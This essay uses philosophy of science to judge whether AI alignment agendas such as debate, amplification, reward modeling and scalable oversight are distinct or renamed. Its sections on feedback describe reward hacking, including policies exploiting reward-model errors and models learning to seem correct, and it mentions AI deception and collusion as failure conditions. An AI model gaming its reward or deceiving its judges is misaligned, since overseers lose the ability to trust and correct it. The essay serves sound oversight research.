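# How to tell whether AI alignment research agendas are distinct or relabeled variants

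## The question and the proposals it concerns

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their users intend. Researchers divide it into agendas, which are named lines of work such as debate, amplification, reward modeling and scalable oversight. The work within an agenda may share a method or an aim, or sometimes little more than a group of collaborators. Two names can therefore refer to two different ideas, or to one idea that two groups reached separately.

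Anyone who funds, joins or reviews alignment work has to judge whether agendas are distinct or relabeled, usually with little help. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual index of the field, sorts about 800 links under dozens of agendas, but its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry. One link is to a call for proposals from the funder Open Philanthropy, which offered $40 million for work in 21 research areas. According to the first review in the series, in 2023, the field had no common knowledge of what people had abandoned, what they had renamed, or how projects related to one another. The compilers of *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) hoped to show funders what already had money, but admitted that "this proves to be hard". Newcomers have difficulty too. According to Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety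 Research Directions*, the AI company's alignment team often meets researchers who want to reduce catastrophic risk but struggle to find concrete technical work to do on it.

### What a wrong answer costs

Mistaking one idea for several makes a set of safety methods look stronger than it is. Dung and Mai (2025) work through the arithmetic in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Suppose developers use ten safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten, and harm follows only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of harm is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. If the safeguards always fail together, the chance is one in ten, the same as with a single safeguard.

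Readers can overcount evidence in the same way. Arb Research lists the paper *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* under weak-to-strong generalization (training a strong model on a weaker one's labels) and again under a broader heading for using existing models to align further ones. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* also appears under two agendas. Double listing is reasonable in an index because it helps people find papers, but a reader who tallies results by agenda will count each of these papers twice. Suppose a reviewer gives an idea even odds of being sound, then reads an experimental result that is three times as likely if the idea is sound as if it is not. The result should move the reviewer to odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. A reviewer who sees the same result under two headings and mistakes it for two independent findings will arrive at 9 to 1, or 90%.

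The opposite mistake is to drop an idea because a different one with a similar name failed. Reward modeling trains an AI system against a learned prediction of human judgments, so it runs into trouble on tasks that people cannot judge. Recursive reward modeling is a proposal to handle those tasks by having AI assistants help people judge them. If someone sees plain reward modeling fail on such a task and then rejects every proposal with "reward modeling" in its name, they reject the proposed fix without testing it.

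### How a model learns from feedback

These proposals all concern the signal from which an AI model learns. In reinforcement learning, that signal is a reward, a number that scores what the model has just done. The model being trained is called the policy. It produces an answer or takes an action and receives a reward, and the training algorithm then adjusts it to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the rules of a game can supply the score, with a positive reward for a win and a negative one for a loss. Writing a rule that scores a piece of advice is much harder.

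Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human preferences in place of the missing rule. People pick the answer they prefer from each pair, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. In the usual version, the reward model gives each answer a score r, and the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73%. The policy then trains to maximize its expected score minus a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, typically the model it started as. In this and the other proposals, the judge is the human or weaker model whose verdict supplies the training signal.

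The policy is trained against a reward model that only approximates what people want. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) explains that training amplifies the reward model's errors because the reward model is the sole target. This leads to reward hacking, in which the policy scores well by exploiting errors in the judge or reward model and neglects the task. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which too much training leaves a policy producing nonsense that still scores highly. The reward model assigns a value to every possible string of text, but only a tiny fraction of those strings mean anything to a person.

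Milder cases occur in ordinary research. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to write critiques and at first rewarded for covering the points that human critics had made. The model learned to write too many critiques, which raised its reward but lowered its benchmark scores. The researchers then switched to a measure that also penalized surplus points, but late in training the model began repeating identical critiques instead.

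How much reward hacking occurs depends heavily on what the reward measures. In one experiment in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model answering questions about charts was rewarded only for the format of its answers. Its reward rose 4.7-fold, while its accuracy rose only 1.1-fold. When the reward also depended on the answer itself, accuracy rose more than four times as much per unit of reward.

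In all these cases, someone could still see that the output was bad. Feedback fails more seriously when the work is too hard for the judge to check. *Deep Learning for Physicists* notes that human raters may mark down a correct answer they cannot follow. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* cites findings that reward models favor answers that look correct to people over answers that are correct. A policy trained on such feedback learns to be convincing, and the problem does not show up in its scores. In a 2023 announcement quoted in *Linkpost introducing superalignment*, OpenAI concluded more generally that current methods rely on people's ability to supervise AI, and that people will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves.

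### The proposals

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI on work its supervisors cannot fully check. People also use the term loosely for the methods meant to solve it.

Reward modeling is the method behind RLHF, and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) developed it into a research direction. In its recursive form, people use AI systems they have already trained to help them evaluate the next one. Paul Christiano's proposal, amplification, has a person answer hard questions with the help of copies of a model, trains the model on those answers, and repeats the process with the improved copies. Debate trains models to argue against each other before a judge, on the assumption that the truth is easier to argue for than a falsehood.

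Weak-to-strong generalization instead trains a strong model on labels from a weaker supervisor, in the hope that the model will do better than the labels. Dung and Mai report that it has done so in experiments on some tasks but not on others. The agenda also includes tracking where such supervision fails as models improve, according to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025), a page on the website that accompanies Arb Research's index.

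### Disagreement over how they relate

Even the people who designed these proposals have been unsure whether they differ. When the reward modeling paper came out in November 2018, several of them discussed it in the comments under Vika's forum post *New safety research agenda* (2018). One commenter, Wei Dai, asked whether the new agenda was a subset of Christiano's, since Christiano had already written about using reward modeling recursively. If it was, he reasoned, Christiano's agenda would gain useful resources, but DeepMind, the AI company that produced the paper, probably had no independent approach to offer.

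Jan Leike, the paper's lead author, replied, "I'm not entirely sure." He and his coauthors had understood amplification quite differently while developing their own idea. By the time of the exchange, he saw it as a framework broad enough to include debate, recursive reward modeling and even the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and he could not easily say what it excluded.

Christiano wrote that recursive reward modeling fits his framework, though he understood that its inventors had reached it mostly independently. Debate does not fit on its face, but he and Geoffrey Irving, who had proposed debate, both thought it nearly equivalent to amplification, in the sense that probably both would work or neither would. For a funder, knowing whether two proposals would succeed or fail together is more useful than knowing whether one is formally a case of the other, because funding both would not spread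 the risk. However, Christiano offered no evidence in the exchange that debate and amplification are nearly equivalent.

Proposals that fit the same framework may also fail independently. In the later discussion under *Linkpost introducing superalignment*, Christiano observed that amplification and recursive reward modeling both break tasks into parts and train successively smarter models, but said the arguments for their safety are fairly different. The argument for amplification depends on whether a large hierarchy of people consulting one another would reason well. The argument for recursive reward modeling, as he understood Leike's version, depends on whether teams of weak AI systems can compete with strong ones. If he is right, refuting the argument for amplification would not refute the one for recursive reward modeling.

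Published taxonomies do not settle whether two agendas are distinct. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) puts debate, amplification, recursive reward modeling and weak-to-strong generalization under scalable oversight, and RLHF under a separate heading. Dung and Mai group their techniques in much the same way, but also assess whether each would fail under seven general conditions, including a sudden jump in AI capabilities and an early tendency of models to fake good behavior. They reach the same conclusion for weak-to-strong generalization and RLHF on every condition except collusion between AI systems, which cannot arise in RLHF because the feedback comes straight from people. They reach opposite conclusions for weak-to-strong generalization and amplification on six of the seven conditions, even though both are classed as scalable oversight.

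These verdicts rest on argument, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They also say in their discussion that amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, although their summary table marks it as prone to neither. That would reduce the disagreement to four of the seven conditions, but the shared heading would still be a poor guide to what fails together. A shared aim is even weaker evidence that agendas are the same. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) counts 24 agendas that address the difficulty of specifying human values, and nobody would call them all versions of one idea.

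### The procedure

A more reliable comparison takes five steps, with criteria that come mainly from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. The first step is to check what each name has referred to, since the same word may have covered different proposals at different times. The second is to write down the claims essential to each agenda. The third is to try to restate one agenda as the other and note what gets lost. The fourth is to look for evidence that would separate them, such as a result that would count against one but not the other. The fifth is to decide in advance what would count as progress on each, so that nobody can redefine success after seeing the results.

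The answer may depend on how finely one describes the agendas. Irving and his coauthors argued in 2018 that debate is a form of amplification, because the contest between the debaters amplifies what the judge can do. Dung and Mai mention this argument but set it aside because they treat the human's direct role in breaking up the task as central to amplification, and debate has no such role. Christiano wrote in the 2018 exchange that the human "isn't really an essential part" of amplification, which makes the feature Dung and Mai use to distinguish the two optional. Both descriptions are valid, since Dung and Mai describe a particular training procedure and Christiano describes a family that could include many procedures.

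The right level of description depends on the decision being made. The talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* divides a debate-based safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) into smaller research problems. The speaker hopes that replacing debate with another scalable oversight method would leave the same underlying problems. If so, a researcher choosing which of those problems to work on can treat debate and its substitutes as one agenda, but a developer choosing a method to train a model still needs to distinguish them.

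## What makes separate research efforts one programme

Researchers often revise their theories and still regard themselves as working on the same project. Philosophers of science have tried to say what stays the same when this happens, and their answers also help decide whether two projects with different names are really one. The most useful answer for this purpose comes from Imre Lakatos.

### Lakatos's criterion

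A general theory rarely predicts anything observable on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives the example of Newton's three laws of motion and his law of gravitation. Nobody could work out from these laws alone what the night sky will look like. An astronomer also needs assumptions about the positions, masses and velocities of the planets, including the earth. If the prediction fails, logic shows only that at least one of the laws or assumptions is false, so the astronomer has to decide which to reject.

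Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, defined a research programme by what its members blame when a prediction fails. The programme is a series of theories that share a hard core, a set of claims that the researchers refuse to blame. They instead change the auxiliary assumptions around the core, which Lakatos called the protective belt. He called the rule against blaming the core the negative heuristic. The positive heuristic is a partly worked-out plan for developing the belt, so that researchers know what to try next and need not respond to every anomaly.

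Lakatos illustrated this in lectures with an imaginary case. A planet strays from the path that Newton's laws and the usual assumptions predict. A Newtonian astronomer suggests that a small unknown planet is disturbing its orbit, calculates where that planet must be, and plans a bigger telescope to look for it. When the telescope finds nothing, the astronomer suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the planet, calculates where the cloud should be, and sends a satellite to check. When the satellite also finds nothing, the astronomer questions the theory behind its instruments. The astronomer has now revised assumptions about the number of planets, the contents of the space between them and the workings of the equipment, but has never considered revising the law of gravitation.

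Lakatos thought such persistence was reasonable as long as the repairs kept predicting new things and some of those predictions came true. Real astronomers did much the same with Mercury, whose orbit shifts in a way Newton's theory could not explain. They knew of the problem for decades but kept the theory until Einstein offered a better one.

Lakatos's reconstruction of Newton's own work shows the positive heuristic most clearly. Newton first treated the sun as a fixed point with a single point-like planet going around it. By his own third law, the planet must also pull on the sun, so he had both revolve around their common center of gravity. He then added more planets, gave them size, made them spin and let them pull on each other. He made the early changes to resolve theoretical difficulties, not to account for conflicting observations. On this account, Newton knew that his first models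 were false and knew roughly what would replace them.

Under Lakatos's definition, two theories belong to the same programme if they share a hard core, even if their protective belts differ. An astronomer who blames a dust cloud and one who blames the satellite are working in the same programme. Descartes and Newton worked in different programmes, although both offered explanations for the motions of planets, comets and tides. Descartes's followers held that bodies act on each other only by contact, and they denied the action at a distance that Newton's gravitation required. Gholson and Barker (1985) explain this difference in *Kuhn, Lakatos, and Laudan*, which compares the three philosophers using episodes from physics and psychology.

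Rival programmes can also borrow from each other without merging. Einstein's programme adopted a set of equations, the Lorentz transformations, from the programme it replaced. By the same reasoning, an alignment agenda that uses another agenda's training method may still be distinct.

### Where Kuhn and Laudan draw the line

Thomas Kuhn, whose account of science Lakatos was trying to improve on, grouped scientists by their paradigm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* separates two meanings of the word. In the broad sense, a paradigm is everything a scientific community shares, including its theories, instruments, values and metaphysics. In the narrow sense, it is an exemplar, a solved problem that others treat as a model, such as Ptolemy's calculations of planetary positions or Lavoisier's use of the balance in chemistry. Scientists use an exemplar to find new puzzles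 and ways to solve them, and they judge later solutions against it. Kuhn thought scientists come to agree on theory and method because they admire the same piece of work.

Larry Laudan replaced the research programme with the research tradition, a family of theories with shared views about what the world contains and how to study it. Those views can change, and a tradition can drop any single element as long as some continuity remains. In Lakatos's account, by contrast, the hard core never changes, according to Peter Godfrey-Smith's lecture slides, *WITT 2020 slides 14 Frameworks* (2020). Laudan (1981), in *The Philosophy of Progress*, dismissed that core as an "arbitrarily-imposed irrefutability" and argued that even the methods of science have changed over time.

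Theories can also move from one of Laudan's traditions to another. The lecture slides *Lakatos Laudan Feyerabend* give the example of Sadi Carnot's 1824 theory of heat engines, which treated heat as a substance, by analogy with water. Later physicists kept Carnot's main result but dropped the assumption that heat is a substance.

The three accounts classify the astronomy of Copernicus, Kepler, Galileo and Newton differently. On the common reading of Kuhn, it was a revolution in which Newton's paradigm replaced Aristotle's. By Lakatos's criterion, the four cannot have belonged to a single programme because, according to Gholson and Barker, nobody has found a core principle that all of them accepted. Laudan can count them as one evolving tradition because Copernicus shared some principle with Kepler, Kepler with Galileo, and Newton with each of his predecessors, though not the same principle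 in every case. Gholson and Barker prefer Laudan's classification because the four and their successors plainly saw themselves as developing one body of ideas.

A smaller episode in psychology is closer to the case of an alignment agenda. In the early 1950s a group of mathematical psychologists held that learning is gradual and that cues in the environment become conditioned to responses. By 1960 one of them, W. K. Estes, had concluded from his own experiments that learning happens all at once or not at all. Frank Restle, another leading figure, then restated the theory so that learners pick a hypothesis and test it. He had grown tired of the old version partly because its equations were so hard to work with. Many of the same people kept building mathematical models of learning, but they had given up their original claims.

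Gholson and Barker write that the psychologists in this episode abandoned one programme for its rival, but later they cite the same events as a clear example of a programme whose core changed. Both descriptions fit the facts, and the choice between them depends on whether one wants to follow a group of researchers or a set of claims.

The claims matter more for deciding whether two alignment agendas are distinct, because one discovery could undermine both if they rely on a common assumption. Laudan's traditions do not guarantee a common assumption. If each member need only share something with the others, refuting the claim that links two of them may leave a third unaffected. Kuhn's exemplars are not much better for this purpose, since two teams may copy the same experiment while relying on different explanations of why it worked. Lakatos's criterion is stricter, but it splits a long-lived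 agenda in two whenever its essential claims change, even if everyone involved feels that they have continued the same work. Laudan's account is the better guide to the history of such a group.

Gholson and Barker raise a further case against Lakatos that is easier to answer. In the second quarter of the 19th century, physicists thought of light as a wave in an elastic solid called aether, which filled all of space and every transparent object. To explain why light bends on entering glass, some assumed that the aether in glass differs from the aether outside in elasticity but not in density, and others assumed the reverse. The two groups of theories contradicted each other, whereas a programme in Lakatos's sense is a single chain of theories, each replacing the last. But if the elastic aether goes in the core and the assumption about density in the belt, the physicists were pursuing two variants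 of one programme. Alignment teams can likewise disagree about details while depending on the same central claim.

### How to find a hard core

Lakatos gave no procedure for identifying a hard core. He wrote that a core is irrefutable by the "methodological decision" of its supporters, which suggests that someone announces the core, but scientists seldom do. Allan (2016), in *Imre Lakatos*, endorses the philosopher Alan Musgrave's objection that not every supporter of a programme treats its core as untouchable. Musgrave drew on the history of Newtonian mechanics, in which some Newtonians responded to anomalies by suggesting changes to the mathematical form of the law of gravitation.

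Lakatos admitted that one can reconstruct a programme's core only with hindsight. Paul Feyerabend argued that even hindsight needs clear rules, because otherwise a historian can select whatever material suits the conclusion. Allan, who accepts most of Lakatos's account, offers no solution.

The best way to identify an agenda's core is to list its failures and note what researchers changed after each one and what they kept. The core consists of the claims they kept even though changing them would also have removed the problem. This last condition excludes assumptions that survived only because no failure bore on them. For example, even if every experiment on debate used questions in English, English would not necessarily be part of debate's core.

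Musgrave's objection does less damage to a core identified in this way, because what matters is that the Newtonian programme kept its law through one anomaly after another, whatever individual members proposed. Allan suggests that it kept the law because Newtonians could understand gravitation geometrically. An influence that spreads evenly from a point covers the surface of a growing sphere, so it weakens with the square of the distance, as light does. A law adjusted to fit one anomalous orbit would have lost that explanation. Researchers may protect a claim because too much depends on it, without deciding to protect it. This suggests testing any candidate for the core by also asking what the rest of the agenda would lose without it.

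Feyerabend's worry partly remains. Two people can read the same history and disagree about which assumption a failure called into question, and a young agenda may have too few failures to show a pattern. The researchers' own statements matter more in these cases.

*The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2022) sets out the core and belt of its own field, which uses artificial neural networks to model the brain and behavior. In its account, the core is the claim that such networks offer the best way to understand the brain's computations, representations and learning mechanisms. The belt contains more specific hypotheses, such as that convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, are good models of human vision.

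This division affects how Doerig and colleagues interpret bad results. For example, small alterations to an image can make a network misclassify it when a person would not. They conclude that current networks lack some mechanism that makes human vision more robust, and that finding it would improve the next models. A critic might instead conclude that neural networks are the wrong model of human vision.

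However, researchers who state their own core may define it too broadly. Doerig and colleagues' stated core calls for models grounded in sensory input, yet they also accept models of language that take whole words as input. They reject any rigid definition, say that the work shares a family resemblance, and include most neural network models that can test hypotheses about the brain. Their core does exclude some approaches, such as attempts to replicate a whole brain in full biological detail. But it commits researchers to a tool more than to any particular account of how the brain works, so it is hard to think of an experiment that would count against it. They also judge their own programme "highly progressive". A self-written core is useful evidence, but one should still compare it with what the researchers have changed and what they have left alone.

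### The objection that alignment is pre-paradigmatic

People in the field often call alignment research "pre-paradigmatic". The term comes from Kuhn's account of immature sciences, in which competing schools disagree about theories, procedures and even metaphysics, and spend much of their effort arguing about fundamentals. One might object that if alignment is in that state, it has no settled programmes to tell apart, and criteria taken from the history of physics do not apply.

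This is a stronger objection to Kuhn's criterion than to Lakatos's. Without an agreed model solution, a field has no paradigm in Kuhn's narrow sense. Lakatos expected several programmes to compete at once. A hard core requires only that some group of researchers keeps certain claims fixed while changing others, even if the rest of the field disagrees.

The objection does point to a difficulty with evidence. Newton's followers and Descartes's disagreed about forces, but they could test their theories against the same planets and tides. Alignment researchers disagree about how much experiments on today's models reveal about far more capable ones. Some expect a method that works now to keep working, while others think success on current models is almost uninformative. Two groups may therefore disagree about whether the same experiment calls for any repair.

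Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, argues that the field should not try to fit into a single paradigm. A paradigm modeled on the natural sciences might lead researchers to neglect whether their results are useful, and one built on a particular definition of the problem might narrow the field too early. Shimi instead divides the work into three parts: what kind of AI systems people will end up building, what it means for those systems to behave well, and how to make them do so. Anyone who proposes a solution makes assumptions about the first two, often without stating them.

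Splitting large proposals in this way shows where they agree. Debate and amplification both concern models that learn from a training signal that comes from people, so a comparison of the two can focus on their procedures. A proposal for AI that does not learn from such a signal would differ from both, whatever its procedure. Shimi acknowledges that the parts are not independent. For example, the question of whether a model has picked up unintended goals during training arises only for trained AI.

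Thomas Kwa, another researcher, thinks people in the field misunderstand the term "pre-paradigmatic". In his reading of Kuhn, a paradigm is an approach proven by solving problems that rival groups also consider important. Kwa thinks researchers can't create one by explaining their frameworks to each other until they settle on an average, and would do better to learn which problems other groups care about and solve some of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar account, in which the pre-paradigm period ends when one school solves the shared problems impressively enough to draw followers from the others. If Kwa is right, calling alignment pre-paradigmatic means that no approach has yet won over its rivals. Any two of those approaches could still rest on the same idea or on different ones.

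### From theories to designs

Lakatos's criterion needs a larger adjustment because most of these agendas are proposals for building something. Newton's law, if true, holds whatever astronomers do, but debate is a training procedure that its developers can redesign. Debate's central claim therefore has to be about what happens when someone carries out the procedure.

Success also means something different in engineering than in science. Doerig and colleagues report that, as of 2014, the networks with the best scores on engineering benchmarks were better at predicting brain activity. With later networks, better performance no longer brought better predictions of how neurons fire. This is a problem for scientists who want to understand the brain, but not for an engineer who only wants the networks to do the task. Alignment researchers want AI systems to behave in a certain way, so the core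 of a proposal should specify the behavior.

The hard core of an alignment proposal can then be a claim that a given procedure yields a given behavior under stated conditions. For reward modeling, a first attempt might be that if people can judge a task well, then training a policy to score highly on a learned prediction of their judgments will make it do the task as they intend. Without the condition, the claim would be much too strong, since it would cover tasks that nobody can check. But a condition that assumes too much, such as that the reward model has no errors for the policy to exploit, would make the claim nearly empty because it would assume away the main difficulty.

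The protective belt is everything developers can change while still making the same claim, such as the size of the reward model, the number of human comparisons or the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Researchers who had trained a model to write critiques repaired the belt when they began to penalize surplus points. The positive heuristic is the plan for getting from early versions to useful ones. Researchers may begin with tasks whose answers they already know, as Newton began with a single point-like planet, and intend from the start to replace them with more realistic ones.

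Stating the conditions also helps when two procedures seem to give the same result. Programmers can write many calculations either as a loop or as a function that calls itself. The two methods can in principle compute the same things, but on a machine with limited memory, the self-calling function may run out of space on a problem that the loop completes. Similarly, the suggestion that debate and amplification would probably succeed or fail together might hold for ideally trained models but not for the ones developers can produce.

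The conditions should include how capable the model is relative to its judge. Researchers can already test claims about models somewhat stronger than their judges by using current models with weak judges. Such experiments do not cover claims about models far beyond human ability. An agenda that needs the second kind of claim has a different core from one that needs only the first, even if both use the same training code.

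## Step one: check what each name has referred to

Psychologists have long worried about names because they can measure things like intelligence and self-control only indirectly. The jingle fallacy is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy is assuming that two things differ because their names do. *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities* (Hanfstingl, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) traces the first to Edward Thorndike's 1904 book on mental measurement and the second to Truman Kelley's 1927 book on educational tests, which used "intelligence" and "achievement" as its example.

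*The jingle fallacy in comprehension tests for reading* describes two widely used tests that are both meant to measure reading comprehension. If they measured the same skill, people who did well on one would tend to do well on the other, but the scores correlated at only 0.21 in one study and 0.15 in another, where 1 is a perfect match. Grit, which psychologists introduced as sustained passion and perseverance for long-term goals, is a likely case of the jangle fallacy. *A Conceptual Framework to Integrate Research Programs on Self-Regulation in Education* (Wortha, Gerjets and colleagues, 2026) points out that measures of grit closely resemble those for conscientiousness and motivation, which account for most of what grit could explain about academic achievement.

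Wortha and colleagues consider jingle fallacies easier to deal with, since researchers only have to split a broad term into more precise ones. Hartman (2026), in *Beyond redundancy*, replies in effect that researchers must first notice these fallacies. Standard statistical tools are good at finding two measures that overlap, so researchers concentrate on redundant names and neglect names that cover several things.

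When comparing alignment agendas, the first error to rule out is the jingle fallacy, which is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name. If a name has changed its meaning, a reviewer may compare one agenda's 2016 version with another's 2022 version without realizing it. A reviewer can check for this by collecting dated definitions of each name and asking whether work that qualified under the old definition would still qualify under the new one.

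### How scalable oversight changed its meaning

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) presented scalable oversight as one of five practical research problems. Its example is a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, the robot's reward would depend on how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so the robot has to learn mostly from quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot rewarded only for leaving no visible dirt might hide the mess under a rug.

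"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes scalable oversight as a problem in which the judge is competent but short of time. Its main suggestion is semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts but must do well on all of them. The agent might learn that asking the user "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a full inspection, and later that checking for dirt predicts the user's answer. As a first experiment, the paper proposes revealing the reward on a random 10% of attempts at a simple control task, then checking whether the agent learns nearly as fast as with full feedback.

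*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. Under this definition, the judge may be unable to evaluate the work even with plenty of time. The paper cited the 2016 paper for the term and shared its first two authors, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah. A reader who checked only the citation and the author lists would conclude that the term's meaning had not changed.

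*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) had already described the shift. It recommended semi-supervised learning for ordinary systems to save human effort, but argued that for an AI with general intelligence the issue becomes safety, because such a system may be too clever for its designers to tell whether it is deceiving them.

The older meaning remained in use. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) still defined scalable oversight as supervising models effectively with limited resources and bandwidth. It considered mistakes that people make through lack of time or care tractable, but considered their inability to judge difficult tasks, even with perfect information and extended time, fundamental. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, attributed the problem to both the cost of frequent evaluation and the difficulty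 of evaluating complex behavior.

Bowman and colleagues' experiment also combined lack of ability with lack of time. People answered hard questions with the help of an unreliable AI assistant. In one task, the questions came from specialized exams, so participants often lacked the knowledge to answer alone. In the other, participants had five minutes to answer questions about a story of roughly 5,000 words, which normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. The time limit was a substitute for a lack of ability, but a good result on the story task is more direct evidence about judges who lack time than about judges who lack ability.

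The change in what "scalable oversight" means matters most for reward modeling. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) listed training a model to predict the reward as an approach to scalable oversight, and cited a version that used direct human feedback. By 2022 this was the established method. Bowman and colleagues expected new techniques to build on RLHF, but said further development would be needed for models with important knowledge or abilities that people lack. This explains why a 2025 taxonomy could list RLHF and scalable oversight separately. Evidence that reward modeling saves human effort is evidence of progress on the 2016 problem, but it may be irrelevant to overseeing the more capable models discussed in 2022.

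### A problem, a family of methods or an agenda

Even within one paper, "scalable oversight" can refer to several things. Bowman and colleagues use it for a problem, the ability to provide reliable supervision, and the techniques that might provide it. They also lay out what they call a research agenda for scalable oversight.

Papers differ on which methods count as scalable oversight. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) recognizes three types: breaking tasks into parts, having a powerful model give feedback according to written principles, and debate. Bowman and colleagues put amplification, recursive reward modeling and self-critique in one group and debate in another, and add market-making, a variant of debate with a single debater. They also count simply talking to the model and questioning its answers. The 2016 list included hierarchical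 reinforcement learning, in which a top-level agent delegates to sub-agents, but theirs does not.

The methods also depend on different assumptions to work. Debate, for instance, depends on honest arguments having an advantage over dishonest ones, while talking to a model depends on people noticing when its answers are inconsistent. One of these assumptions could be false even if the other is true.

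Bowman and colleagues' agenda is more specific, but it is a plan for experiments. People without expertise try to get reliable work out of a model that knows more than they do, and experts check the result only at the end. The design works with any oversight technique. *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of AI safety benchmarks, instead describes who works on scalable oversight. It reports strong interest among researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic who belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and little engagement from the wider AI research community. This is useful to know, but it doesn't explain what scalable oversight is.

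Scalable oversight is therefore best understood as the name of a problem. A problem has no hard core, because it contains no claim that an experiment could refute. Debate is a proposed method for solving this problem. If debate failed completely, scalable oversight would be harder to achieve but not mistaken. Asking whether the two are distinct agendas confuses a method with the problem it is meant to solve. A reviewer who finds "scalable oversight" in a grant application should replace it with the applicants' proposed method before comparing it with anything else.

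### Whether amplified oversight is a new name

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), uses the term "amplified oversight". The aim is to make human feedback on an AI system's output as good as it would be if people understood all of the system's reasons for producing it and had unlimited ability to reflect. The methods include AI-written critiques, debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling, all of which Bowman and colleagues had included under scalable oversight.

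The aim is not new either. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* had described scalable oversight from the AI's point of view as "If the designers understood what I was doing, they would approve of it."

The company's own labels also suggest a renaming. In October 2024, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan's *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024) listed scalable oversight among their team's subgroups. A few months earlier, Bridgers, a member of the team, had given a talk on helping human raters, published as *Scalable Oversight* (2024). Shah and Farquhar's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) put the work on helping raters under the heading "Amplified Oversight". Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's profile of the company, *Google Deepmind*, lists an amplified oversight team and refers readers to scalable oversight for related work.

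The 2025 definition is narrower than some uses of the older term. It covers methods that improve the human training signal, so the plan treats weak-to-strong generalization, which accepts a flawed signal, as a way to sidestep the task. In the plan, amplified oversight is meant to address specification gaming, where the reward itself is flawed, but not the other source of misalignment, goal misgeneralization, where a model pursues an undesired goal in situations unlike its training.

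"Amplified oversight" is thus probably a new label for the team and a narrower term for the concept than "scalable oversight". Anyone who counts the two as separate agendas commits the jangle fallacy, at least for the methods that fall under both. The name also invites the jingle fallacy because it resembles "amplification", which is only one of the methods it covers. Shah and Farquhar say that most of the team's effort goes into forms of debate. They also list a method that removes the AI's incentive for multi-step reward hacks without making the overseer more capable, so the team's label covers more than the definition in the plan.

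### Expert lists

Reading definitions one by one is slow, and a reviewer may not know which names to check. The reviewer can use maps of the literature to find agendas that may be close together.

The simplest map is a list that experts sort by hand. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology* explains how the compilers of the 2025 index chose and sorted its links. They collected over 3,000 candidates and had a language model filter them and propose an agenda for each. The model missed things systematically, so the compilers went through the filtered links by hand and reclassified them. They started with the previous year's categories, split or merged agendas as they worked, and ended with about 70. Ten friends reviewed a draft of about 80 pages, then the compilers asked 50 researchers to check the parts closest to their expertise.

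Readers still found errors. A commenter from AE Studio reported that three of the company's outputs were listed with correct links but with titles that matched no real paper or post, apparently because a language model had invented them. A critique listed in the same entry did not exist, and its web address was a placeholder. Such errors are especially likely to mislead anyone who compares agendas by name, because the invented titles sounded like the company's real work.

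The categories also depend on what the compilers want to emphasize. In 2024 they divided the field first into controlling AI and understanding it. In 2025 they divided it by whether a method looks inside the model. They also say the agendas now depend less on charismatic people and more on types of solution. An agenda could therefore move to a different part of the list even if the research hasn't changed.

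A longer list also doesn't mean that an agenda is doing better. The index grew from about 300 links in 2024 to about 800 in 2025, but the compilers estimate that the field grows by only about 20% a year. They attribute the increase partly to searching harder.

### Maps based on authors and references

Software can also draw maps from publication records. A co-authorship network links two researchers if they have written a paper together. Roytburg and Miller (2025) used such networks in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* to measure how much AI safety researchers work separately from AI ethics researchers, who concentrate on present harms such as bias.

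Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept the 6,442 that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model also judged relevant. A paper counted as pure safety if all its matches were safety keywords (2,874 papers), as pure ethics if all were ethics keywords (2,959), and otherwise as mixed (609). They then classified each author the same way, using all of that author's papers, and limited the author network to the 4,564 people who had written at least two.

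In that network, 83.1% of collaborations linked people in the same category, a far higher share than in 1,000 versions of the network with the labels shuffled at random. Only 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the fields.

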